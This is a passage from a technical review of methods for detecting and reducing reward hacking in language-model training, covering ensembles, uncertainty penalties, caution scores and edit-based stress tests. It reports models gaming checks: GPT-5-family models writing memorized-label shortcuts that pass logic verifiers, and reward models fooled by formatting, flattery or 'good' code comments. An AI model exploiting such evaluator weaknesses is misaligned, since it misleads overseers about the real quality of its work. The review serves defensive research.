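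Using separate preference data would help only if the people who supplied them had different habits, but the preference for longer responses recurs across datasets. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two methods of reducing this preference in reward models more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. Length is sometimes a sign of quality, so removing a shared preference for it can introduce new errors.

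Choosing judges from different families has not consistently reduced shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. In Kohli's panel, however, the average correlation was only 0.05 higher within families than across them, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most similar. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective size to 1.93, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly reports that a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

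Lower correlation also does not guarantee fewer shared errors. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

A partner from another family may reduce ρ, but it may also be less accurate, which raises the first term. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and judge whether a claim is true. For one type of classifier, pairing models across families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

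Hossain and colleagues had more success by mixing models of different ability. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 on RewardBench. But independent errors help a panel only if the added judges are accurate enough. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

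Using diverse models does not correct an error in the instructions they all follow. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines language models trained to satisfy a rubric, a written list of criteria, with another model checking each criterion. Stronger checkers greatly reduced the number of criteria that the trained model only appeared to satisfy. But when the rubric left out important kinds of failure, checkers that used it rated the trained model higher, while judges without the rubric rated the original model higher. A checker from another model family would have used the same incomplete rubric.

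## Penalising disagreement during selection and training

A developer can subtract the disagreement between reward models from their average score, rather than only flag it. If disagreement marks exploited errors, the penalty should steer the optimizer away from hacked responses and yield better responses than the plain average would. The plain average is the right comparison because averaging already cancels some of the individual models' errors, so a penalized score that beats only a single reward model may do so because of the averaging.

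*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly states the underlying assumption that the expected reward error is at most some increasing function of the disagreement among models and among annotators. In simple grid worlds with simulated annotators, discounting rewards on this basis cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The assumption fails for errors that all the models and annotators share, which can be large even when disagreement is zero.

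The test is indirect, because even an informative signal can make selection worse if the developer gives it the wrong weight.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose J reward models give a response the scores r₁, …, r_J, on a common scale. The main options are:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_J)/J
- the minimum, also called the worst case, which is the lowest of the J scores
- a penalized mean, which is the mean − w × variance, where w sets the strength of the penalty. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead.

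In this made-up example, five reward models score three responses, and w is 0.5:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| C | 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.35 |

Response B has a high mean only because one model scores it 8, and both conservative rules rank it last. The penalized mean ranks C first, but the minimum ranks it below A.

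The right value of w depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a weight that suits one ensemble may be far too strong for another. Subtracting the standard deviation avoids this problem.

### The gold-model experiment

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported the first major positive result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In the main experiments, they trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the finetuning seed. They also repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate annotator disagreement.

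With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. The mean, the minimum and the penalized mean all achieved gains of up to roughly this size, so much of the benefit came from using an ensemble at all. Penalizing disagreement did help with noisy labels, where the mean eventually overoptimized and the other two rules did not.

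In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules alone reduced but did not eliminate overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during training. When they optimized the mean, the variance between reward models nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%, which is unsurprising because that training directly rewards low variance. The growth without the penalty fits the hypothesis better, because it shows that optimizing an average leads to responses on which the models disagree. But it doesn't show that the responses with the most disagreement were the most overrated.

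This setup also favors ensembles. The gold model defines true quality, so any bias that all five reward models learn from it counts as correct. Labels are reversed at random, so the errors don't push the models toward any particular feature, whereas human annotators may consistently favor longer or more confident answers.

### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the rules on real preference data. For TL;DR, these are the win rates of the best of 64 summaries, as judged by the larger T5 model, for ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining:

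| Reward model size | Single model | Mean | Mean − standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |

The conservative rules did slightly better for the smallest reward models, and the mean did best for the other two sizes. Varying the pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule, since the mean of the largest models reached only 87.3% when the models differed just in finetuning.

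On Helpfulness, the mean performed best at every size. For the largest reward models at n = 32, the win rate was 77.9% for a single model, 81.6% for the mean, 79.7% for the mean minus the standard deviation and 79.2% for the minimum. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore removed about half of the mean's gain over a single model.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it can move the language model much further from its starting point. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained against the smallest Helpfulness reward models and halved the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, the larger model's scores fell in every case:

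| Reward used in training | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Same pretraining, mean − standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Different pretraining, mean − standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

The penalty helped a little when the models shared their pretraining and hurt when they did not. If disagreement were a strong sign of hacking, one would expect a clearer benefit here, where overoptimization was severe.

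### An audit with exact answers

These win rates come from a learned judge trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab compared six aggregation rules for selecting answers on GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong. Five reward models scored 32 candidates for each of 120 test problems.

Selecting by the mean gave a correct answer for 12 of the 120 problems. The minimum, the penalized mean and a rule that weights models by the covariance of their errors each gave 13. CARE, a method meant to correct for influences common to all the judges, gave 11, and the best single model gave 9. No rule was distinguishable from the mean. The weighted rules had an estimated advantage of 0.8 percentage points over the mean, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 4.2.

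The rules differed more in how much they overstated the winner's quality. Covariance weighting was the only alternative that overstated it no more than the mean did. Using all five models instead of one also raised the share of correct winners by 2.8 points on average, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

The audit covers one task and one very weak language model, which solves 3% of the problems per attempt. Only 41% of the problems had any correct candidate. The data can't rule out an improvement of 4 points, which would be large next to the mean's 10%, so the result is best read as a failure to find a benefit rather than as evidence that there is none.

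### What an uninformative penalty costs

The division into shared and individual error helps explain why these differences are small. In the simplest case, where disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, subtracting it just adds noise. For the two ensembles of five from the earlier example, the error variance under each rule would be:

| Ensemble | Mean | Penalized mean, w = 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
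| Half of the error is shared | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| No error is shared | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

A mild penalty does little harm when most of the remaining error is shared, while taking the minimum does more harm because it relies on a single extreme score. The mean should therefore do best, followed by the penalized mean and then the minimum. In best-of-n selection, Eisenstein and colleagues found that order in every case except the smallest TL;DR models when the reward models had different pretraining. The order was less consistent when they shared pretraining.

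A variance penalty makes sense if some responses have noisier scores than others. By the winner's curse formula, a response with average score R has an expected quality of R/(1 + v), where v is the error variance of the average and true quality has a variance of 1. For small v, the penalty should be about R × v. If the five models share no error, the expected variance between their scores is 4v. A response that scores 2 should then lose about 2v, which is half of that variance and corresponds to w = 0.5. Coste and colleagues also found that 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, although their scores may have been on a different scale.

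The developer has to estimate that variance from a handful of scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical relative error of this estimate as √(2/(J − 1)) for normally distributed scores from J models, which is 71% for five models. Many apparent differences in disagreement will therefore be due to chance.

Adding more scores may not help much, at least when they come from heads on a shared network. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) tests different numbers of heads on a model that scores reasoning steps. Going from 10 to 50 heads would cut the relative error from 47% to 20%, but average best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.4%.

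### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all follow from one formula. Imagine an opponent who can shift weight toward the reward models that give a response its lowest scores. The opponent pays a cost for departing from equal weights, equal to λ times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The response's score after the opponent's best move is

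effective score = −λ × log[(e^(−r₁/λ) + … + e^(−r_J/λ))/J].

When λ is very large, changing the weights is too expensive and the result is the mean. As λ approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately

mean − variance/(2λ),

and this is exact if the reward follows a normal distribution. The variance penalty is therefore the same rule with w = 1/(2λ).

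The approximation can be very inaccurate for small ensembles with outliers. With λ = 1, the full formula gives response B in the table above a score of 1.2, while the variance penalty gives it −1.5, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. The variance also can't distinguish a high outlier from a low one. If four models scored a response 3.8 and the fifth scored it −3.2, it would have the same mean and variance as B, but the full formula would give it −1.6. An optimizer that searches for high scores is more likely to find responses like B, which one model overrates.

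Despite this, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance version as the default, since five or ten scores are too few to estimate finer details of the distribution. They also propose setting λ to the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, so that w needs no separate tuning. A KL penalty of 0.01 would give w = 50, but Coste and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning experiments. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that λ and the KL penalty can be set separately, but the developer must then tune w.

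The paper has no experiments. It clarifies what each rule assumes, but all the rules depend on the spread of the scores being a good measure of how wrong the scores might be.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, so some methods train a single model to predict its own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues train a reward model to predict quantiles of the rating a response might receive. They use the median as the score, and a wide spread between the quantiles indicates that the model is uncertain about the rating.

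The method, UARM, then checks these ranges against ratings held out from training, which is called conformal calibration. It finds how wide a band of quantiles must be to contain the actual rating 90% of the time, and uses the width of that band as the measure of uncertainty for each new response.

During reinforcement learning, UARM gives uncertain responses less influence. The common training algorithm GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a concise, useful answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20. The padded answer raises the group average to 9, so training discourages the good answer. UARM multiplies each response's adjusted score by

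signal variance / (signal variance + that response's noise variance),

where the noise variance comes from the width of its band. If the band for the padded answer is wide, its influence shrinks to almost nothing.

The experiments suggest that uncertainty tracks errors on ordinary responses. Pan and colleagues measured the mean squared error of UARM and an ensemble on the half of the test responses where each method's uncertainty was lowest, and that of a basic reward model on a random half. On HelpSteer, the error was 0.387 for UARM, 0.433 for the ensemble and 0.611 for the basic model. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 0.383, 0.473 and 1.481. Part of the improvement may come from more accurate predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

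Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only predictions on fixed datasets. They leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work and note that the calibration may fail when training shifts the responses. Selection alone can also make it fail. If 10% of ratings fall outside their bands, and half of those responses are overrated, a pool of 64 contains about three of these overrated responses. They are the most likely to be selected, so a band that is right 90% of the time for ordinary responses can be wrong much more often for selected ones.

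### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Developers can also apply caution before reinforcement learning begins, by keeping the language model close to its starting point. One method for this stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. A DPO-trained model still implies a reward for each response, based on how much training raised the response's probability. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to these implied rewards, taking the lowest across several trained models.

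In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report that conservative DPO training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model at three levels of conservatism, then used reinforcement learning to optimize each version against the average score of three reward models. They used accuracy on GSM8K to measure true quality. Hacking damage, measured by adding up how far the reward ran ahead of accuracy during training, was 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism, 43.0 at the middle and 145.8 at the highest.

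The evidence for this paradox is weak, since three unrelated numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The researchers also strengthened the KL penalty during reinforcement learning along with the earlier conservatism, so their effects are hard to separate. They attribute the paradox to conservative training making responses less varied, but the measured entropy was almost identical at all three levels, and in the derivation in their appendix, entropy rises with conservatism.

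The damage measure may be faulty. It divides accuracy by its starting value plus a tiny constant, and in the least conservative run the gap between reward and accuracy reached about −3 million. This would happen if the measured starting accuracy was zero and accuracy later rose to around 36%. The measure leaves out negative gaps, so it could have missed any hacking in that run.

In the same experiment, responses moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data as conservatism increased, from a distance of 0.175 at the lowest level to 0.163 at the highest. Yet disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09. This suggests, from only three data points, that reward models do not necessarily agree more on familiar responses.

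### Caution: penalizing unfamiliar responses

The method that Yu and colleagues call caution penalizes unfamiliarity directly and needs only one reward model. It works as follows:

1. Sample ordinary responses from the language model.
2. Run them through the reward model and record its internal features at a chosen layer.
3. Train a second, smaller network to predict those features.
4. For each new candidate, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score.

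The predictor should do well on responses like those it was trained on and badly on unusual ones, so a large error suggests that the reward model may be scoring an unfamiliar response. The idea reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards prediction errors to encourage exploration.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K and tested it there and on two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

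| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Prediction error only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline at large n and raised the peak by 3.3 points. The paper also reports a 15.5% relative gain, which compares caution's best result with the reward model's result at n = 512. When both are measured at n = 512, the gain is 13.4%.

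Picking the most predictable response, without using the reward model, beat ordinary best-of-n on all three benchmarks and beat the combination on the two harder ones. Some of caution's benefit may therefore come from favouring typical answers, which works well when the language model's typical answer is correct, rather than from detecting exploited errors.

One of the paper's examples supports the same conclusion. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000 candidates, and caution moved it to 996th. On another problem, caution moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues think the long solution probably looked unfamiliar because it lacked the required answer format. Caution correctly lowered its rank, but a wrong solution in the required format might have passed.

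The choice of features matters a lot. When the predictor had to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at its best weight. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse, apparently because it could predict unusual responses too. The best weight depends on how reliable the reward model is, so tuning the weight requires some measure of true quality, as with HedgeTune.

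### Disagreement and unfamiliarity compared

Caution can catch some errors that disagreement misses, and the reverse is also true:

| Response | Disagreement | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, and all reward models overrate it in the same way | Low | High |
| Familiar, but the reward models make different errors | High | Low |
| Familiar, and all reward models overrate it in the same way | Low | Low |
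| Unfamiliar but excellent | Often high | High |

The first row describes the very long answers from the earlier example. An ensemble penalty would barely affect them, while caution could lower their scores. Sycophantic answers may belong in the third row. If the language model often agrees with users' false beliefs, the predictor has seen many such answers, and neither signal will stand out.

The last row describes a drawback of both methods. Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, where true quality depends only on familiar features and the reward model is wrong only about unfamiliar ones. In that setting, unfamiliar features never make a response better. A rare correct solution to a hard problem violates this assumption, and caution may then reject the best candidate.

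It remains unclear which signal is more useful for real reward hacking. Yu and colleagues did not compare caution with an ensemble in their main experiments, because they consider training several reward models too expensive in practice. Their results also come from reasoning problems with checkable answers, while much of the evidence on ensembles comes from summaries and conversations.

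## Rewording the response or renaming the task

The remaining kind of perturbation keeps the reward model fixed and changes something that should not affect the score, such as the wording of a response or the names of the objects in a task. Such an edit can expose an error that swapping reward models would miss because they all share it, as long as the edit changes the feature that causes the error.

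As before, suppose a score is the sum of true quality q, shared error c and individual error u. If an edit turns response y into y′, the score falls by

r(y) − r(y′) = [q(y) − q(y′)] + [c(y) − c(y′)] + [u(y) − u(y′)].

Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone cannot separate quality from shared error. Editing a response adds the assumption that its quality stays the same, so the first bracket is zero and any change in the score is a change in error. In the earlier length example, cutting the 200-word answer to 100 words without losing anything useful would lower all five scores by 8 to 12 points.

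The equation also shows how the test can fail. If the edit lowers quality, a sound response should score lower. If the edit leaves the exploited feature in place, a hacked response will still score high. And if the reward model's scores change erratically with any rewording, the error terms will change for both sound and hacked responses.

### Renaming the objects in a puzzle

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where logic guarantees that the edit is harmless. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and lists which trains go east and which go west. A language model must write a short logical rule that explains the difference. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also skip the reasoning and answer "train0 goes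 east". A program that only checks the directions of the listed trains accepts both answers.

Their method, Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, checks every answer on the original puzzle and on a copy with all the trains and cars renamed. Colors and other attributes stay the same. The rule about red cars works on both versions, but the memorized label fails on the copy, which has no train0. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The language model answers only once, so sampling randomness cannot cause a difference between the two checks.

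The benchmark has 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the number of shortcuts, with the share of hard puzzles solved by a real rule in the last column:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
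| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Helff and colleagues report totals of 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts for GPT-5-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, although the high-effort row adds up to 83. More effort increased both real solutions and shortcuts. On hard puzzles at high effort, GPT-5-mini found about 110 real rules and 59 shortcuts, so shortcuts made up roughly 35% of the answers that passed the ordinary check. For GPT-5-nano, the share was about 96%.

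Some shortcuts looked like rules. In one case, GPT-5 wrote a properly formed rule that a train goes east if it has one of a long list of cars, each identified by name. Someone skimming the answer might accept it, but the rule fails when the cars are renamed.

The models that the researchers believe had no reinforcement learning with automatic checks, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced no shortcuts. But such training doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Olmo-3 32B had it and produced none, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more of it, produced 13.

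A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary check and the other by the renamed check. In the ordinary run, the rewards under the two checks stayed close until about step 250. Then the ordinary reward kept rising while the renamed one leveled off, and by the end they differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run rewarded by the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. There was apparently only one run of each kind, but the result makes sense because a model gets no reward for memorized labels under the renamed check.

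Renaming the trains cannot make a real rule fail, so P(unstable | sound) is zero here and a single failure shows that the answer is not a real rule. A pass is weaker evidence because the trains' attributes keep their values. An answer that just listed the exact combination of colors and lengths for each eastbound train would also pass, even though it gives no general rule.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, uses a similar check with a weaker guarantee. It withholds 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten tests, and flags a program as a potential hack if it passes every visible test but fails a withheld one. A program written in good faith can also fail this check, because a withheld test may cover a case that its author got wrong, so a human reviewer has to confirm each hack. An honest mistake can't trigger the renaming check, because renaming repeats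 the same case instead of testing a new one.

### Harmless edits that change the ranking

No edit to ordinary prose is as certain to leave quality unchanged as renaming is, and reward models often misjudge responses after edits that a person would ignore. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edits to pairs of responses from RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better, and tested ten highly ranked reward models on the results. An edit such as adding quotation marks might justify a slightly lower score, so the main measure was whether the better response still ranked first when both received the same kind of edit.

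These are some of the results for one 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B:

| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | 91% | 89% |
| Add typos from neighboring keys | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with look-alike characters | 90% | 59% |
| Swap the answer formats of right and wrong math solutions | 95% | 73% |
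| Add the comment "bad" to both programs | 93% | 93% |
| Add "bad" to the right program and "good" to the wrong one | 93% | 22% |

The last edit adds a comment to every line of code, which doesn't change what the program does. All ten reward models lost at least 35 percentage points of accuracy on it, and eight fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping reward models would miss a shared error like this, and an optimizer could exploit it by labeling its own code as good.

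Replacing letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets shows a different problem. A human reader sees no change, so the edit preserves quality about as well as any edit to prose can, yet it leaves the reward model little better than guessing. Nobody had optimized these responses to exploit how individual letters are encoded. The scores moved because the reward model is brittle, and they would have moved for sound responses too.

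The paraphrase result gives a rough estimate of the false positives to expect. Accuracy fell by 16 points, so at least 16 of every 91 correctly ranked pairs, or 18%, must have changed order. If a paraphrase test flagged the same share of sound winners, its likelihood ratio would be at most about 5.7, even if it caught every hacked one. The ratio would probably be lower with more than two candidates, because a larger pool has more near-ties at the top. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers paraphrased the prompt and both responses, while a developer might reword only the winner. Some of the changes in order may also have been justified, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and nothing guaranteed that they kept the original meaning.

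Rewording the task can have an even larger effect. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) keeps a robot's recorded behavior fixed and rewords the instruction. When the rewording shifted the perspective between action and goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout changed their verdicts between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Because the behavior is fixed, a changed verdict shows that the judge is unreliable and gives no reason to suspect the robot. Models trained specifically to score robot behavior were much more stable.

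### Training reward models on paraphrases

One remedy is to make the reward model less brittle before using it. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each response y in the training data to give y′, and trained the reward model to minimize

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²,

where s is the human rating of the original response and α, set to 10, is the strength of the penalty. The second term penalizes the reward model for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase.

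On the harder conversations in the benchmark, this reduced the average loss of accuracy under edits from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Merely adding the paraphrases as extra training examples reduced it to 12.9. The benefit extended to edits the reward model had not seen in training, such as typos and irrelevant text. But more than half of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. The rest came from higher accuracy on the edited pairs, which rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety questions, accuracy fell on both the original and the edited pairs.

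Even so, the trained reward model seems better at selecting responses. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, a language model judge preferred the trained model's picks in up to 59% of cases.

This training should reduce false alarms in diagnosis because sound responses keep their scores more often. It can also make hacked responses more stable. If a response flatters the user and so does every paraphrase of it, giving all the versions the same undeserved score satisfies the penalty. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* likewise found that a scorer can be robust to paraphrases and still be systematically wrong.

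### The Evaluator Stress Test

A brittle scorer reacts to many kinds of edits, while an exploited feature should matter mainly when the edit touches it. The Evaluator Stress Test, which Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, developed for language models and other trained agents, makes use of this difference. For a text response, it works as follows:

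1. Make five format edits, such as turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keep the length within 5%.
2. Make five content edits, which paraphrase the text or extract its key information but keep the layout.
3. Check that each edit preserves the meaning.
4. Score every version and compute the average drop in score for each kind of edit, called Δ_format and Δ_content.
5. Calculate the ratio

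G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a small constant meant to prevent division by zero. A response with G above a threshold, here 0.6, counts as hacked.

The check in step 3 is automatic: one model measures how similar the two versions are in meaning, and another estimates whether each implies the other. Both scores must exceed a set threshold. Edited summaries must also keep most of the names and other key entities. In a sample of 100 edits of each type, people judged about 87% equivalent to the original.

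Preserving the meaning mattered a lot. The false positive rate was 6.2% with the usual checks but 18.3% when format edits failed them. Akter and colleagues also found 23 cases where an edit passed the checks but people saw a change of meaning. In those cases, the correlation between G and human labels was only 0.31.

Together with two other detectors, the test achieved 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula for G nevertheless has serious problems, which the paper's two case studies help to show:

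| Response | Judge's score | Human score | Δ_format | Δ_content | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive text with many bullet points and headings | 8.2 | 5.1 | +0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |
| Clear, concise summary | 8.1 | 7.9 | +0.08 | +0.15 | 0.35 |

The paper states that G lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither drop is negative. The content edits raised the first response's score by 0.12, so its G is 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6. The threshold still classifies both cases correctly. But if the edits had raised the score by 0.35, G would have been 0.31/(−0.04), or about −8, and the test would have cleared the response.

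G also ignores the direction of the changes. In one experiment, adding bullet points and headings raised scores by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08. By the paper's definitions, Δ_format is −0.23 and Δ_content is +0.08, which gives a G of about 1.5. Reversing both signs gives the same G. But a response that loses points when its formatting changes may owe its score to that formatting, while one that gains points from extra formatting evidently had not fully exploited it.

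A third problem arises when the reward model is robust. Both kinds of edits are supposed to preserve meaning, so neither should change a sound response's score much. G is then the ratio of two small random numbers. For example, score drops of 0.02 and 0.01 give a G of 0.67, enough to flag a response whose score hardly changed.

The difference Δ_format − Δ_content would avoid these problems. The content edits serve as a control for how much the score moves under any rewording. The difference is +0.43 and −0.07 for the case studies, and 0.01 for the two tiny drops. It would need its own threshold, which would depend on the scale of the judge's scores.

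Akter and colleagues also offer a proof that a high G guarantees a minimum overstatement. At a threshold of 0.6, the minimum is 1.5 × Δ_content, less an allowance for imperfect edits. This minimum is negative for the repetitive response, the clearest case of hacking, so the proof guarantees no overstatement there. The proof also depends on an unstated assumption that the judge does not underrate the edited version. Suppose a response and all its edited versions have a true quality of 0.8. A brittle judge correctly gives the original 0.8, but gives the reformatted version 0.5 and the paraphrase 0.7. G is then 0.75 and the supposed minimum overstatement is 0.15, although the original score is right.

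The test also works mainly on hacks that depend on formatting. It caught 76% of those, but only 11 to 18% of the responses that relied on confident false claims, flattery or invented citations, since turning a list into a paragraph doesn't make an invented citation less convincing.

### Rewrites that change too much

Even when a developer knows which feature to test, changing only that feature is difficult. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* that language models tend to make other changes, such as correcting typos. In one experiment, they added typos only to movie reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that they started with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but the rewrite had also fixed the typos, so the increase does not by itself show that the reward model dislikes initial vowels.

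Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the same review back so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is what one would expect. The method measures

r(second rewrite, with the feature restored) − r(first rewrite, without the feature).

If the original lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the method subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so the unwanted changes it makes tend to cancel out. This requires that those changes are the same in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the feature.

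Using the correction, Reber and colleagues found that much of the apparent preference for long responses in real reward models may come from other differences between long and short texts. But their method estimates an average over many responses. For a single winning response, the unwanted changes may not cancel, so a developer would need several rewrites and should still expect some noise.

An edit can also change only the intended feature and still alter true quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used double rewriting to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The tested models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too. If a response scores lower without its list, it may therefore be worse without it. With flattery, by contrast, language models used as judges chose the more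 flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Human judgments of a sample of edited pairs can thus show how much of a change in score reflects a change in quality.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also object to training on paraphrases because style and content are hard to separate. One of their alternatives is to pair two unchanged answers with an unrelated question and train the reward model to treat them as tied, since neither is useful. Combined with examples that teach the model to recognize real differences in quality, this was more accurate than the baselines on 21 of 23 edits from a reproduction of reWordBench.

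The same idea could serve as a test. If a reward model still scores the winner far above the runner-up when both answer the wrong question, it is probably rewarding something other than relevance, such as length or layout. The test doesn't rewrite responses, so it can't damage a good one. But it would miss exploits that depend on the question, such as agreeing with a user's false belief.

### When an edit is diagnostic

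The experiments suggest two requirements. The edit must preserve what the developer wants from the response, preferably in a way that someone can prove, and it must change a feature that the developer already suspects:

| Edit | Preserves quality | Changes a suspected feature | Likely reason for a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names in a logic puzzle | Yes, by logic | Yes, memorized names | A shortcut |
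| Look-alike characters | Yes, for a human reader | No | A brittle scorer |
| General paraphrase | Usually | Only by chance | A brittle scorer, changed meaning or an exploit |
| Removing a list | Not always | Yes, formatting | An exploit or a real loss of quality |

Failing either requirement can sharply lower the likelihood ratio. Suppose an edit lowers the scores of 80% of hacked winners and 10% of sound ones, for a ratio of 8. If the edit also damages quality, so that 40% of sound winners lose points, the ratio falls to 2. If it instead leaves the exploited feature intact, hacked winners may lose points no more often than sound ones, and the ratio falls to 1.

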